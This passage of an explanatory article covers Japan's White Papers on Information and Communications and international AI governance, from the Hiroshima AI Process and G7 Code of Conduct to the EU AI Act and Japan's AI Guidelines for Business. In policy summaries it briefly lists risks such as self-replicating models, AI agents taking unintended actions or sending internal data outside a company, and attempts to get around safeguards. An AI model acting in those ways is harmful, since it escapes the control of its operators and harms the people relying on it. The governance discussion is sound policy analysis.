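# The Hiroshima AI Process and AI governance in Japan's White Papers on Information and Communications

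## What the White Paper is, and what the 2023 edition said about AI

The White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan is an annual government report on the country's telecommunications, broadcasting, postal and digital sectors. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which makes policy for those sectors, first published it in 1973. Since 2023 the White Paper has also covered Japan's part in AI governance, the rules, guidelines and institutions through which governments try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of this coverage concerns the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on advanced AI among the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, joined by the European Union). The talks began on the instruction of the G7 leaders at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. The White Paper also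 covers domestic measures, from voluntary guidelines for business to a safety institute and then, in 2025, an AI law.

Each edition has two parts. The first is a special feature on a theme that changes every year. The second has one chapter of market statistics and one on MIC's policies in each field, along with "policy focus" pages on work the ministry considers topical or a priority. The 2023 edition gave about 50 pages to the feature, whose theme was data flows, and about 200 to the second part, according to MIC's slide summary, *令和５年「情報通信に関する現状報告」（令和５年版情報通信白書）* (2023). MIC's *Overview of the 2024 White Paper on Information and Communications* describes two themes for the following year, the Noto Peninsula earthquake and life with new digital technologies. The 2025 feature treated digital services as social infrastructure, according to MIC's *Overview of the 2025 White Paper on Information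 and Communications in Japan* (2025). AI did not get the whole feature until 2026.

MIC publishes the White Paper in Japanese and English, and the two versions don't always match, so the Japanese is safer where exact wording matters. For example, they differ on Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in March 2023. In the English text, the Italian data protection authority complains that OpenAI had a legal obligation to justify collecting personal data. In the Japanese text, MIC's *新時代の強靱・健全なデータ流通社会の実現に向けて* (2023), the authority makes the stronger complaint that it doubted any legal basis for the collection existed.

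A bigger reason for caution is that MIC reports here on policies it helped to make. The minister who signed the preface to the 2023 edition had co-chaired one of the meetings the book describes. The White Paper is therefore strong evidence of the Japanese government's position, including what it wanted to stress in a given year, but weak evidence of whether the policies worked. In the overview of the 2024 edition, for instance, MIC writes that Japan has "been at the forefront" of G7, G20 and OECD discussions on AI. The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington (CSIS 2025), however, found that Japan's national AI strategies had put less weight on ethics and governance than those of other countries, and that the 2022 strategy referred to governance far less often than foreign strategies of 2020 to 2022 did. Someone who read only the White Paper would miss this second assessment.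 Both can be true, since MIC is describing diplomacy and CSIS is describing strategy documents, and counting references is a rough way to measure priorities.

Readers may also confuse MIC's White Paper with a series published by the ruling Liberal Democratic Party. The party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) comes from a subcommittee of its policy council, which issued its first AI White Paper in spring 2023, a few months before MIC's 2023 edition. The 2026 document is entirely about AI and consists of proposals to the government, including a suggested national goal. The party writes that the 2025 AI law grew out of a framework it had proposed. MIC's White Paper is the better source for what the ministry itself did or agreed to.

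### From Takamatsu to the G20, 2016 to 2019

MIC's *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026) begins its account in April 2016, seven years before the Hiroshima summit, when Japan hosted a meeting of the G7's information and communications ministers in Takamatsu. It says that Takaichi Sanae, the minister at the time, proposed eight principles for AI research and development: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. She also proposed continuing the discussion at the OECD, and the other countries agreed.

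*AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト* (上河辺, 2023), written outside the ministry for the Japanese foundation JIPDEC, matches this account and adds the domestic side. It describes an expert conference that MIC's research institute ran from October 2016. In July 2017, MIC published draft guidelines for AI development, meant for international discussion. In March 2019, the Cabinet Office settled a single set of principles for the whole government, the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which Japan put to the G20 as its chair that year. MIC published guidelines for AI use in August 2019.

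The OECD finished first, adopting its Recommendation on AI, usually called the OECD AI Principles, in May 2019. MIC describes it as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It has five principles for everyone involved in developing or operating AI. In the revised wording that MIC cites, these are inclusive growth and well-being; respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. It also lists five tasks for governments, including investing in research, preparing workers for a changing labour market and cooperating across borders.

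The OECD principles and the Takamatsu list mostly overlap. Both cover transparency, security, safety, privacy and accountability, though nearly anyone drafting AI principles in those years would have included these. The OECD text has no separate heading for user assistance or controllability, and Japan's eight principles did not include inclusive growth. MIC claims only that the OECD text came out of discussions that built on inputs such as Japan's, and it does not trace any particular OECD clause to Takamatsu.

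A month later, at a ministerial meeting in Tsukuba in June 2019, the G20, which includes China and India, agreed on AI principles for the first time. The principles were built on the idea of human-centred AI, and the leaders endorsed them at the Osaka summit. This account comes from MIC's *ICT国際戦略の推進* (2023), the 2023 edition's section on international strategy. The section presents the Takamatsu meeting as the start of G7 debate on the digital economy in general, with AI as one entry in a chart. By 2026 AI had become far more important to the ministry, and that year's edition describes the same meeting as the place where Japan began to lead on "trustworthy AI", an idea it traces through the OECD and Hiroshima to Japan's AI law.

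All of these texts are soft law, which is guidance without legal force. A government or company that ignores the OECD AI Principles faces criticism at most, whereas a court or regulator can enforce hard law. Soft law is quicker to agree on, and countries with very different legal systems can sign up to it. Japan had worked with soft law on AI since 2016, and it took the same approach when it next chaired the G7.

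### Takasaki and the summit mandate

That turn came in 2023. On 29 and 30 April, MIC, the Digital Agency and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry hosted the G7's digital and technology ministers in Takasaki, in Gunma Prefecture. The 2023 edition covers the meeting in a three-page policy focus, MIC's *G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma*. There were six themes:

1. cross-border data flows, and "data free flow with trust", Japan's phrase for moving data across borders under adequate safeguards
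2. secure and resilient digital infrastructure
3. a free and open internet
4. innovation and emerging technologies
5. responsible AI and AI governance
6. competition policy in digital markets

The ministers agreed on an action plan to promote interoperability in AI governance. Interoperability here means arranging different countries' rules so that a company can satisfy several of them with the same work. For example, if two countries with different laws recognise the same technical standard for documenting how a model was tested for risks, a developer only has to prepare that documentation once.

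The idea suited a group whose members were not going to adopt the same law. The ministers' declaration, as quoted in the Daily Excelsior's *G7 countries advocate for global AI governance*, says that "approaches and policy instruments" may vary across the G7 as long as members share the goal of trustworthy AI. The action plan is narrower than the White Paper suggests. MIC's English text calls it the "Action Plan for Promoting Global Interoperability of AI Governance", but the G7 original is about interoperability "between tools for trustworthy AI". It begins with technical standards, which are much easier to agree on than laws. The members resolve to support wide participation in the bodies that write the standards and to raise awareness of the results.

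The main text of the policy focus has one sentence on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), which states that the ministers would hold a forum on it as soon as possible. A footnote adds that the forum would cover AI governance, intellectual property rights, transparency, measures against disinformation and the responsible use of the technology. It would draw on the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international public-private body founded in 2020 that Japan was then chairing.

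Three weeks later this footnote turned into the Hiroshima AI Process. In their communiqué of 20 May the leaders told the relevant ministers to set up the Process through a G7 working group, in an inclusive way and in cooperation with the OECD and GPAI. The subjects in MIC's summary of the instruction are these:

- governance of generative AI
- protection of intellectual property rights
- promotion of transparency
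- action against disinformation
- responsible use of the technologies

This list repeats the Takasaki list. The summit added a name, the authority of heads of government and a deadline. The list was only a suggestion, since *広島ＡＩプロセスについて* (2023), a set of MIC slides from that December, renders the communiqué as saying that the talks "may" include these themes.

The White Paper is slightly inconsistent about the deadline. The policy focus says the discussions are to take place before the end of the year, while the special feature gives the end of the year as the date for creating the Process. The Cabinet Office's *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023), a summary of the leaders' session on 19 May, supports the more demanding reading, since ministers were to start talks promptly and have results within the year.

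In the July 2023 preface to MIC's *White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan*, the minister, Matsumoto Takeaki, wrote that Japan hoped to take the lead on interoperable AI governance and the responsible use of generative AI as the debate spread from the G7 to other governments.

MIC's account of Takasaki and the summit lists what was agreed but omits the disagreements. 白石 (2023), in *【1 分解説】広島 AI プロセスとは？*, a short briefing for the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, reports that European members emphasised regulation while Japan and others cared more about advancing and using the technology, and that observers thought agreement could take time. The briefing also gives a motive that MIC omits, which is that the G7 wanted to take the lead in rule-making while China and others were developing generative AI quickly. Given the split among members, the choice of interoperability looks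 more like something both camps could sign than a technical preference.

### Generative AI in a book about data

The 2023 edition's special feature covers generative AI in three pages of a chapter on new uses of data. The topic comes third, after Web3 (services built on blockchains) and a longer treatment of metaverses (virtual worlds) and digital twins (virtual copies of real things). MIC first distinguishes generative AI from the older "analytical" kind, which finds patterns in data to predict a machine failure or flag spam. It then lists releases from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-4, Google's Bard and Baidu's Ernie Bot in March 2023, and cites a commercial forecast that the world market would grow from 1.2 trillion yen in 2022 to 14.2 trillion in 2030.

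The 2023 White Paper describes the risks of AI mostly through incidents. In September 2022, fake pictures of flooding in Shizuoka Prefecture spread on social media. Someone had made them with the image generator Stable Diffusion in about 14 seconds. In January 2023, artists in San Francisco sued several makers of image generators over copyright. A Japanese company, RADIUS5, released a tool that could imitate an illustrator's style and withdrew it after one day because so many people feared misuse. MIC's response to these cases is mild. It says companies should do more to make sure users know the terms of service, and users should behave more ethically.

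MIC then surveys what governments were doing. Italy had suspended ChatGPT, the British data protection regulator had published eight points for developers and users, the United States was asking for comments on how to audit AI systems, and the EU had formed a task force on ChatGPT and privacy. For Japan, the survey lists the G7. In these pages MIC neither describes nor proposes a Japanese rule or guideline for generative AI. A few pages later, under the heading of international rules and standardisation, it writes that development, use and appropriate regulation all matter, and that Japan should keep working with other countries to improve the conditions for using AI.

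This edition covers AI governance only briefly, as a diplomatic matter. According to the table of contents of MIC's *2023 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2023), sections with AI in their titles take up roughly seven of about 225 pages. The Takasaki report adds three pages, mostly on other topics. MIC's *Outline of the 2023 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2023), a one-page guide to the book, mentions generative AI once, at the end of a list of new services, and does not mention the Hiroshima AI Process.

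Timing explains part of this. The Japanese pages on Takasaki and the summit, MIC's *G7群馬高崎デジタル・技術大臣会合* (2023), carry typesetting stamps of 19 June 2023, only a month after the leaders gave their instruction, so MIC could report the mandate but no results. The ministers adopted their interim statement on 7 September, at a one-hour online meeting chaired by Matsumoto. According to the Cabinet Office's *Ｇ７広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要* (2023), the statement contained an outline of principles for developers of advanced AI, which was to serve as the basis for a code of conduct.

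## The 2024 edition on the Hiroshima principles and code of conduct

The G7 had finished the work its leaders ordered in Hiroshima by the time MIC published its next White Paper, the *2024 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2024). The paper covers the decisive months, September to December 2023, in a single paragraph. It names the texts that the G7 agreed on but includes almost none of their content, so readers have to go to the originals to learn what AI companies are supposed to do.

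### From September to December 2023

The 2024 edition's paragraph starts with the ministers' online meeting of 7 September 2023. According to MIC, the meeting confirmed transparency, disinformation, intellectual property rights, and privacy and personal data as the priority issues. The list in the G7 ministers' statement from that day, taken from an OECD report, also includes fairness, security and safety. The omission matters because safety and security take up much of the final texts, which someone who knew the talks only from the White Paper would expect to be mostly about disinformation and copyright.

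The statement also contained ten draft principles for developers, most of which changed little. The ministers had promised to keep working on intellectual property and data protection, and these topics became an eleventh principle. The first principle, which had covered safety measures before release, now covered a system's whole life. Developers now had to adopt technical standards only "where appropriate".

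In October, Japan presented the unfinished work at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN conference it hosted in Kyoto. MIC's *令和6年版 情報通信白書* (2024), the Japanese text of the same edition, reports that Suzuki Junji, the new minister, described the state of the drafts and that panellists from governments, industry and academia expressed support. Digital Watch's *Opening Session* (2023), a possibly inaccurate summary that software generated from the recording, reports that the Japanese computer scientist Murai Jun wanted someone to monitor whether companies follow the principles and thought independent bodies could help.

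The leaders published the Guiding Principles for developers and the Code of Conduct on 30 October. In the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), they called on developers to commit to the Code and gave ministers until the end of the year to complete a wider package. The ministers did so on 1 December, in a video conference that lasted two and a quarter hours according to MIC's *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2023). The package, the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework, has four components:

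1. the OECD's report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI
2. the Guiding Principles, in one version for developers and one for all AI actors
3. the Code of Conduct
4. joint projects, such as an international challenge to find and test ideas against disinformation

Only the joint projects and the version for all AI actors were new in December. The G7 ministers' statement of 1 December 2023 also includes a work plan for the following year. Members would seek support from more governments and companies, propose ways to monitor the Code, and set up a website listing the organisations that commit to it. The leaders endorsed all of this on 6 December.

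MIC calls the framework the first international policy framework for advanced AI. The G7 ministers claimed only that it was the first successful one made up of guiding principles and a code of conduct, which is easier to defend because the OECD had adopted AI principles in 2019.

### What the G7 asks of developers

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* cover "the most advanced AI systems", including generative AI and foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other products run). The G7 set no technical threshold for "advanced". In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) think this was probably meant to keep up with future progress. The lack of a threshold also leaves a company some room to decide that its own model isn't advanced.

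The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* restates the principles' eleven headings as actions and adds detail under most of them.

| Subject (number) | What the principles ask for | What the Code of Conduct adds |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and risk reduction (1, 2) | Internal and external testing throughout a system's life; monitoring for misuse after release | Seven kinds of danger to consider; prizes or bounties for outsiders who report flaws |
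| Public reporting (3) | A transparency report for each significant new release | The contents of the report, including evaluations, limitations and effects on society |
| Information sharing (4) | Sharing of evaluation reports, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards | Joint work on safety standards; protection of intellectual property in such reports |
| Company policies (5) | Published policies on risk management and privacy | Staff training and regular updates |
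| Security (6) | Protection of model weights, servers and datasets | Limited access to the weights; a programme to detect insider threats |
| Marking of AI content (7) | Watermarks or similar methods where technically feasible | Investment in research on these methods |
| Research and social benefit (8, 9) | Priority for safety research and for uses in climate, health and education | Research topics such as the protection of children; training for students and workers |
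| Standards (10) | Work on international technical standards, and their use where appropriate | Standards for testing, cybersecurity and public reporting |
| Data (11) | Good data quality; protection of personal data and intellectual property | Testing so that systems don't reveal confidential data; safeguards for copyright |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model, so the G7 wants companies to guard the weights like trade secrets.

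The Code is more detailed than the principles and stricter in places, but it is weaker on the transparency of training data. Under the eleventh principle, developers should support "appropriate transparency of training datasets". In the Code, transparency is only one of several measures they could take, and that sentence does not mention training datasets. The Code is therefore less useful to an author who wants to know whether a company trained its model on her books.

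The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* extend the eleven principles to everyone who develops, provides or uses advanced AI, such as a hospital that buys a diagnostic system. The principles apply "when and as relevant and appropriate", and the G7 accepts that some make sense only for developers. A twelfth principle, on responsible use, has no counterpart in the Code. It says that people and organisations should improve their own digital literacy and, where appropriate, that of others, including their understanding of how AI can worsen the spread of disinformation, and should share information about new risks. In Japan, MIC and the economy ministry gave this version its own section in their AI Guidelines for Business, which are non-binding guidelines for companies.

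### The first action as an example

Under the first action of the Code, a developer should look for risks before and after release and reduce any it finds. It should combine several testing methods, such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do something harmful. Some of the testers should be independent outsiders. Testing should take place in secure environments and at several points, especially before the system goes on the market. The developer should document its tests and try to keep its datasets, processes and decisions traceable, so that someone can later work out how a problem arose.

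The G7 names seven kinds of danger:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including help for non-state actors
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software
- risks to health and safety, for example from systems that control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
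- harm to individuals and communities, including bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- chain reactions that could affect a whole city, field of activity or community

Much of this list comes from the voluntary commitments that seven US companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023, published by the White House as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to test for chemical, biological and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, control of physical systems, self-replication, and bias and discrimination. Some of the wording is nearly identical, including the remark that cyber capabilities can also be useful for defence. The G7 added nuclear weapons, critical infrastructure, models that train other models, threats to democratic values, and events that set off a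 chain of harms.

The similarity is unlikely to be a coincidence. The White House had announced in July that it would work with allies on an international code of conduct, and Inflection AI, one of the seven companies, praised the G7 for building on the commitments in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*. Japan chaired and named the talks, but much of what the Code contains about dangerous capabilities came from Washington. MIC describes the American commitments in its pages on US policy but doesn't connect them with the Code.

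The first action leaves the hardest decisions to the developer. If a company's tests show that its new model gives untrained people useful advice on growing a dangerous pathogen, the company should, under the Code, reduce the risk and document what it did. But the G7 provides no way to measure how useful the advice is, no level of risk above which the company must hold the model back, and nobody outside the company to decide. Under the Code, systems should not pose "unreasonable risks", and a general clause in the introduction rules out systems that pose "substantial risks" to safety, but neither term is defined. The company also chooses its own tests and outside testers, and it only has to consider the seven dangers "as appropriate". A competitor could get the same test results, release its model anyway and still maintain that it follows the Code.

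There was a reason not to set thresholds in 2023. The White House described model evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and a fixed threshold might have become outdated. The G7 presents the Code as a living document that it will review and update, so it could in principle add thresholds later.

### What "voluntary" means

The G7 calls the Code "voluntary guidance" for organisations that develop advanced AI. Companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies may all endorse it. As with the OECD AI Principles, a company that ignores the Code risks criticism at most, for example over its absence from the planned website. But the G7 promised to develop monitoring tools, which led to the Reporting Framework, a public questionnaire that the OECD opened in 2025.

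The Code is voluntary, but it can still have legal effects. Habuka and Socol de la Osa point out that companies can refer to it in private contracts, courts can consider it when deciding liability, and governments can build it into their own rules. For instance, a bank could require its AI supplier to follow the Code. If the supplier skipped the testing the Code calls for, the bank could sue for breach of contract in an ordinary court.

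That would help the bank more than a customer whom the system had wrongly refused a loan. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a civil society group, makes a related objection on its *Hiroshima AI Process* page. It welcomes the process as "critical progress" but argues that voluntary commitments won't provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights, and it wants governments to turn the principles into enforceable law.

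The G7 governments disagreed about whether to do that, but they could sign the same text because it leaves the decision to each of them. The Code allows different jurisdictions to take "their own unique approaches" to implementing the actions. The G7 ministers had been more explicit in September, when they listed the options as legal frameworks, voluntary commitments, other instruments or a combination of these.

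Each government could therefore fit the Code into what it was already doing. The EU was about to conclude negotiations on its AI Act, a binding law, and the European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) presented the G7 texts as an international complement to it. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asked developers to sign the Code as soon as possible. The United States got an international version of promises its companies had already made. Japan preferred soft law, which MIC attributes partly to cultural and social norms that differ from those of Western countries. The Code is meant for the period "while governments develop more enduring" rules, so the EU could treat it as a stopgap and Japan could use it as a basis for guidelines.

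The agreement is thinner than it looks because the G7 agreed on what a careful developer does, but not on whether anyone has to do it. The law firm Arnold & Porter titled its article on the Code for companies *The Illusion of International Consensus* (2024). Habuka and Socol de la Osa are more hopeful and find a high degree of interoperability between the Code and the national frameworks of G7 members. But national rules can easily be compatible with a text this general, and the 2023 texts do not oblige a regulator in Europe, for example, to accept a transparency report that a company wrote for the Code.

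### Bletchley, Seoul and the United Nations

The 2024 edition's survey of international discussions covers the Hiroshima AI Process first, before the AI Safety Summit held at Bletchley in the United Kingdom on 1 and 2 November 2023. MIC describes the summit as a response to OpenAI's warning in May that AI might surpass human experts within a decade. MIC considers the summit notable for focusing on "AI safety", meaning the prevention of severe and catastrophic harm, rather than older "AI ethics" concerns such as human rights and fairness.

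The Hiroshima and Bletchley texts both address safety and ethics, although this and MIC's shortened list of priority issues from September make Hiroshima look like the ethics process and Bletchley like the safety one. Two days before the summit opened, the G7 had published a code covering weapons, cyberattacks and self-replicating models. Habuka and Socol de la Osa report that the Bletchley Declaration deals with human rights, fairness, bias and privacy. The two processes differ more clearly in membership, because 29 countries and regions, including China, endorsed the declaration. MIC's account of the summit doesn't mention China.

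South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The agenda expanded to include innovation and the fair sharing of AI's benefits. MIC reports that the summit produced a leaders' declaration, a statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science, and a ministerial statement. According to Habuka and Socol de la Osa, China took part in the ministerial discussions but declined to sign the statement.

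The widest agreement in MIC's survey is the UN General Assembly resolution of 21 March 2024, which Japan co-sponsored and the Assembly adopted by consensus. It encourages states to develop rules for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and it links AI to the UN's development goals and to closing the digital divide between countries. MIC acknowledges that the resolution is not binding but considers the consensus politically significant. MIC also says the resolution reflects discussions in the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7, the G20, the OECD and other forums. That is plausible because Japan co-sponsored the text, but the shared vocabulary is weak evidence of influence from the Hiroshima Process in particular. "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" was already in the title of the White House commitments of July 2023, before the G7 had drafted any principles.

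## The 2024 edition on voluntary guidelines and the EU AI Act

After describing the international talks, the 2024 edition compares domestic AI policy in the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan in about three pages. MIC writes that Japan "currently favors a soft law approach" that relies on companies' voluntary efforts, whereas Europe wants binding law. The ministry attributes this to Japan's different cultural and social norms, which it says give Japan a different view of AI even though it shares Western views on democracy and human rights.

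### Culture as an explanation

MIC attributes Japan's policy to culture, but explains the other three governments' policies mostly by their economic interests. The EU has no technology giants of its own and wanted the strictest rules. The United States has many and "focused on protecting its own companies". The British government hoped that safe AI would bring growth.

The UK's policy weakens this explanation because it was close to Japan's, though the two countries have very different cultures. In March 2023 the UK government published five principles for AI, left existing regulators to apply them, and said it would not pass strict new rules like the EU's for the time being. The United States had also relied on voluntary commitments until October 2023, when President Biden's executive order required some safety assessments. Even with that order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025,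 the EU rather than Japan was the exception among the four in 2024.

Ichikawa (2025) makes the cultural argument more fully in the CSIS paper *Norms in New Technological Domains*, contrasting Christian unease about creating intelligent beings with Shinto and Buddhist traditions that see spirit in all things, and Western films about hostile robots with Japanese stories about friendly ones. Ichikawa argues that Japanese people therefore worry less about future AI threatening humanity, and that there is little demand for precautionary laws. Ichikawa also gives reasons unrelated to religion. Rules that restrict a technology before it has caused harm are hard to enact in the Japanese legal system, and most Japanese companies comply with government guidance anyway.

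*AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), which MIC wrote with the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), gives practical reasons for the choice: an ageing country needs AI to make up for a shortage of workers, laws lag behind the technology, and detailed obligations might hold back innovation. Culture isn't among the reasons given. These reasons would apply in many countries, so culture probably explains only part of the choice.

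### What the White Paper leaves out of the EU AI Act

MIC describes the EU AI Act, which the EU's member states approved on 21 May 2024, as a law with four levels of risk:

- unacceptable risk, which the Act bans
- high risk, which the Act allows if companies meet a list of requirements
- limited risk, where companies must be open with users, for example about the fact that they are talking to a machine
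- minimal risk, with no new rules

Companies that engage in banned practices face fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of annual turnover. For most other breaches, including breaches of the high-risk rules, the limit is 15 million euros or 3%. For large companies, the limit is whichever figure is higher.

MIC's larger omission is the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The only hint of them is a newspaper headline, cited in a footnote, that mentions copyright protection for training data. Article 53 requires these developers to write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Under Article 55, developers of the most powerful models must also test them, including with adversarial methods, reduce serious risks, protect the models against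 theft and report serious incidents to the authorities.

These duties overlap with much of the Code of Conduct, which Japan had spent 2023 negotiating. The EU had turned several of the Code's voluntary actions into law and gone further on training data, where the Code is weak. The White Paper, however, gives the impression that Europe regulates only uses of AI, while the G7 deals with advanced models.

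MIC expected the Act to apply in full around 2026, but this is now out of date. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models in August 2025. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), in The National Law Review, reports that the law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for these uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. The amendment also added a ban on apps that make fake nude images.

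The contrast MIC drew in 2024 is therefore still accurate for the law as written, but less accurate for what companies face today, because the AI Act's requirements for most high-risk uses will not apply to European companies for another year.

### The AI Guidelines for Business

The main Japanese instrument covered in the 2024 edition is the AI Guidelines for Business, which MIC and METI published on 19 April 2024. They combined and replaced MIC's guidelines of 2017 and 2019 and METI's guide to putting AI principles into practice, last revised in January 2022. The government's AI Strategy Council asked for the merger in June 2023, after ChatGPT had made all three documents seem out of date.

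MIC and METI divide companies into three roles. A developer builds and trains AI models, a provider puts them into products and services, and a business user uses these products and services in its work. One company can have several roles. For example, a company that adapts a model with its own data and sells it as a service is both a developer and a provider. Public bodies count as businesses here, but private individuals do not, and neither do people who are affected by a company's AI but do not use it.

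There are ten common principles. The first seven are things that each company should do itself:

1. human-centred AI
2. safety
3. fairness
4. privacy
5. security
6. transparency
7. accountability

The other three, which companies should pursue together with the rest of society, are education, fair competition and innovation. Companies that work with advanced AI should also follow the G7's Guiding Principles, and the ministries included the Code of Conduct in the part for developers.

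How much a company does under each principle should depend on the risk. The company estimates the severity and likelihood of harm, sets goals, designs and runs a management system, evaluates the results, and starts again when circumstances change. The ministries call this cycle "agile governance". Both the EU and Japan call their approach risk-based, but the EU's legislature decides which uses are high-risk, while Japan leaves that decision to each company.

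MIC writes that the draft guidelines "prohibit" AI that unjustly manipulates people's decisions or emotions, but that they are not legally binding, "unlike in the West". The EU bans certain kinds of harmful manipulation by law, and violations can lead to the 35-million-euro fine. In Japan, a company that ignores the guidelines' "prohibition" acts illegally only if it breaks a separate law.

### From version 1.0 to version 1.2

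The ministries revise the guidelines regularly, and METI's slides from July 2025 mention one or two updates a year. The Japanese law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025) dates the first two updates to 22 November 2024 (version 1.01, a minor revision judging by its number) and 28 March 2025 (version 1.1). Version 1.0 separated the risks of older AI from those of generative AI. By version 1.1, the ministries had instead divided the risks into technical ones, which come from the AI system itself, and societal ones, which AI may make worse.

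Version 1.2, of 31 March 2026, is mainly about AI agents, which the ministries define as systems that perceive their environment and act autonomously to achieve a goal. It also covers "physical AI", such as robots that act on what their sensors pick up. The ministries' summary of the changes lists new risks, including actions that nobody intended, more ways for attackers to get in, and agents that send internal data outside the company. Among the new precautions are these:

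- a way for a person to step in before an agent does something with serious consequences
- only the access rights that an agent needs for its task
- regular checks of what an agent has done
- checks that nobody has tampered with a model

The ministries also give developers a useful warning about audits: the reasons a language model produces for a decision may be plausible without reflecting how it reached that decision. They left systems of several cooperating agents mostly for later editions.

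At a METI expert meeting on 5 March 2026, members pointed out that the main text on security says only that companies should take reasonable measures given the technology of the time. They suggested naming specific measures such as sandboxing, which means running an AI system in an isolated environment where it can do little damage. The published version keeps the general wording, but a footnote refers readers to separate technical guidelines on AI security that MIC drew up the same month.

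### Hiring software under both systems

Hiring is a good test of the two approaches because the first example in the White Paper's table of AI risks is a recruitment system that discriminated against women. In a worked case attached to the guidelines, a company uses a machine-learning model to read application forms and judge whether each applicant should pass. The company's AI department is the developer, a team in the hiring department is the provider, and the recruiters, who make the final decision on each applicant, are the users.

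The EU AI Act lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The table compares the two sets of rules, using the Act's 2024 text.

| Issue | AI Guidelines for Business | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Level of risk | The company makes its own assessment | The law classes the use as high-risk |
| Bias | Representative training data and checks for unfair bias | Mandatory checks of the data for bias, and measures to correct it |
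| Human role | A recruiter makes the final decision in the worked case | Competent staff must oversee the system and be able to override it |
| Records | Logs, as far as is reasonable | Automatic logs, which the employer must keep for at least six months |
| Information for applicants | Notice that AI is in use, as far as is reasonable | The employer must tell applicants |
| Rejected applicants | A response to inquiries is "desirable" | A right to an explanation, and to complain to a regulator |
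| Penalty | None | Up to 15 million euros or 3% of turnover |

The Japanese guidelines and the Act are similar on how to build and run the system. The guidelines are slightly stricter on human decisions. The Act requires only that staff be able to oversee and override the software, while MIC and METI also advise companies to train staff not to accept AI outputs blindly and to have them think through the reasons for a decision before approving it. European regulation is also lighter in practice than the term "high-risk" suggests, since a maker of hiring software usually assesses its own compliance without an outside auditor.

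The two approaches differ mainly in what happens when a company does none of this. Suppose the software gives women lower scores and the recruiters approve the results without checking them. From December 2027, a rejected applicant in Europe will be able to demand an explanation from the employer, and a regulator will be able to fine the company. In Japan, she could still rely on the law against sex discrimination in hiring, but she may never learn that the company used software to assess her application, because the guidelines give her no right to find out.

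A Japanese company that sells hiring software in Europe will have to follow the Act regardless of Japan's guidelines. Version 1.2 of the guidelines makes compliance slightly easier, because the ministries added the Act's list of high-risk uses as a reference for companies assessing their own risks.

### Everyday risks and severe ones

The 2024 edition lists 15 AI risks in a table that MIC took from the guidelines. The eight for older AI include bias, misuse of personal data, attacks that corrupt training data, decisions that nobody can explain, and energy use. The seven for generative AI include fraud, leaks of confidential information, false output, deepfakes, and copyright problems. MIC adds that companies should weigh these risks against the benefits, and that the risks alone are not a reason to avoid AI.

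The Code of Conduct overlaps with this list on bias, privacy, disinformation and physical safety. But the table has no entry for help with biological or chemical weapons, for finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, or for models that copy themselves. The White Paper comes closest to the cyber risk in its text on crime, which describes chatbots that write phishing emails. MIC cites an estimate there that phishing emails rose by 1,265% in the year after ChatGPT's release, although the increase doesn't show that chatbots wrote them.

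The revised table in MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (2026) is longer, with 21 entries. The new entries include excessive dependence on AI, unemployment, harm to democracy and the concentration of data and profits. The table still doesn't list weapons or self-copying models, though they could be counted under "misuse" or "attacks on AI systems".

This is understandable because the table is for ordinary companies, and a retailer with a customer-service chatbot can do nothing about biological weapons. Developers of advanced AI can find those dangers in the Code, in the same guidelines. But the White Paper is for the general public, and its table gives readers the impression that the risks of AI are mostly errors, fraud and unfairness. Ichikawa similarly divides AI risks into existing social harms and fears that future AI will threaten humanity's survival,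 and associates the second kind with the West. Help with making a weapon fits neither category well. This misuse of AI doesn't require a superhuman machine, and people can worry about it whatever their religious background.

### The Japan AI Safety Institute

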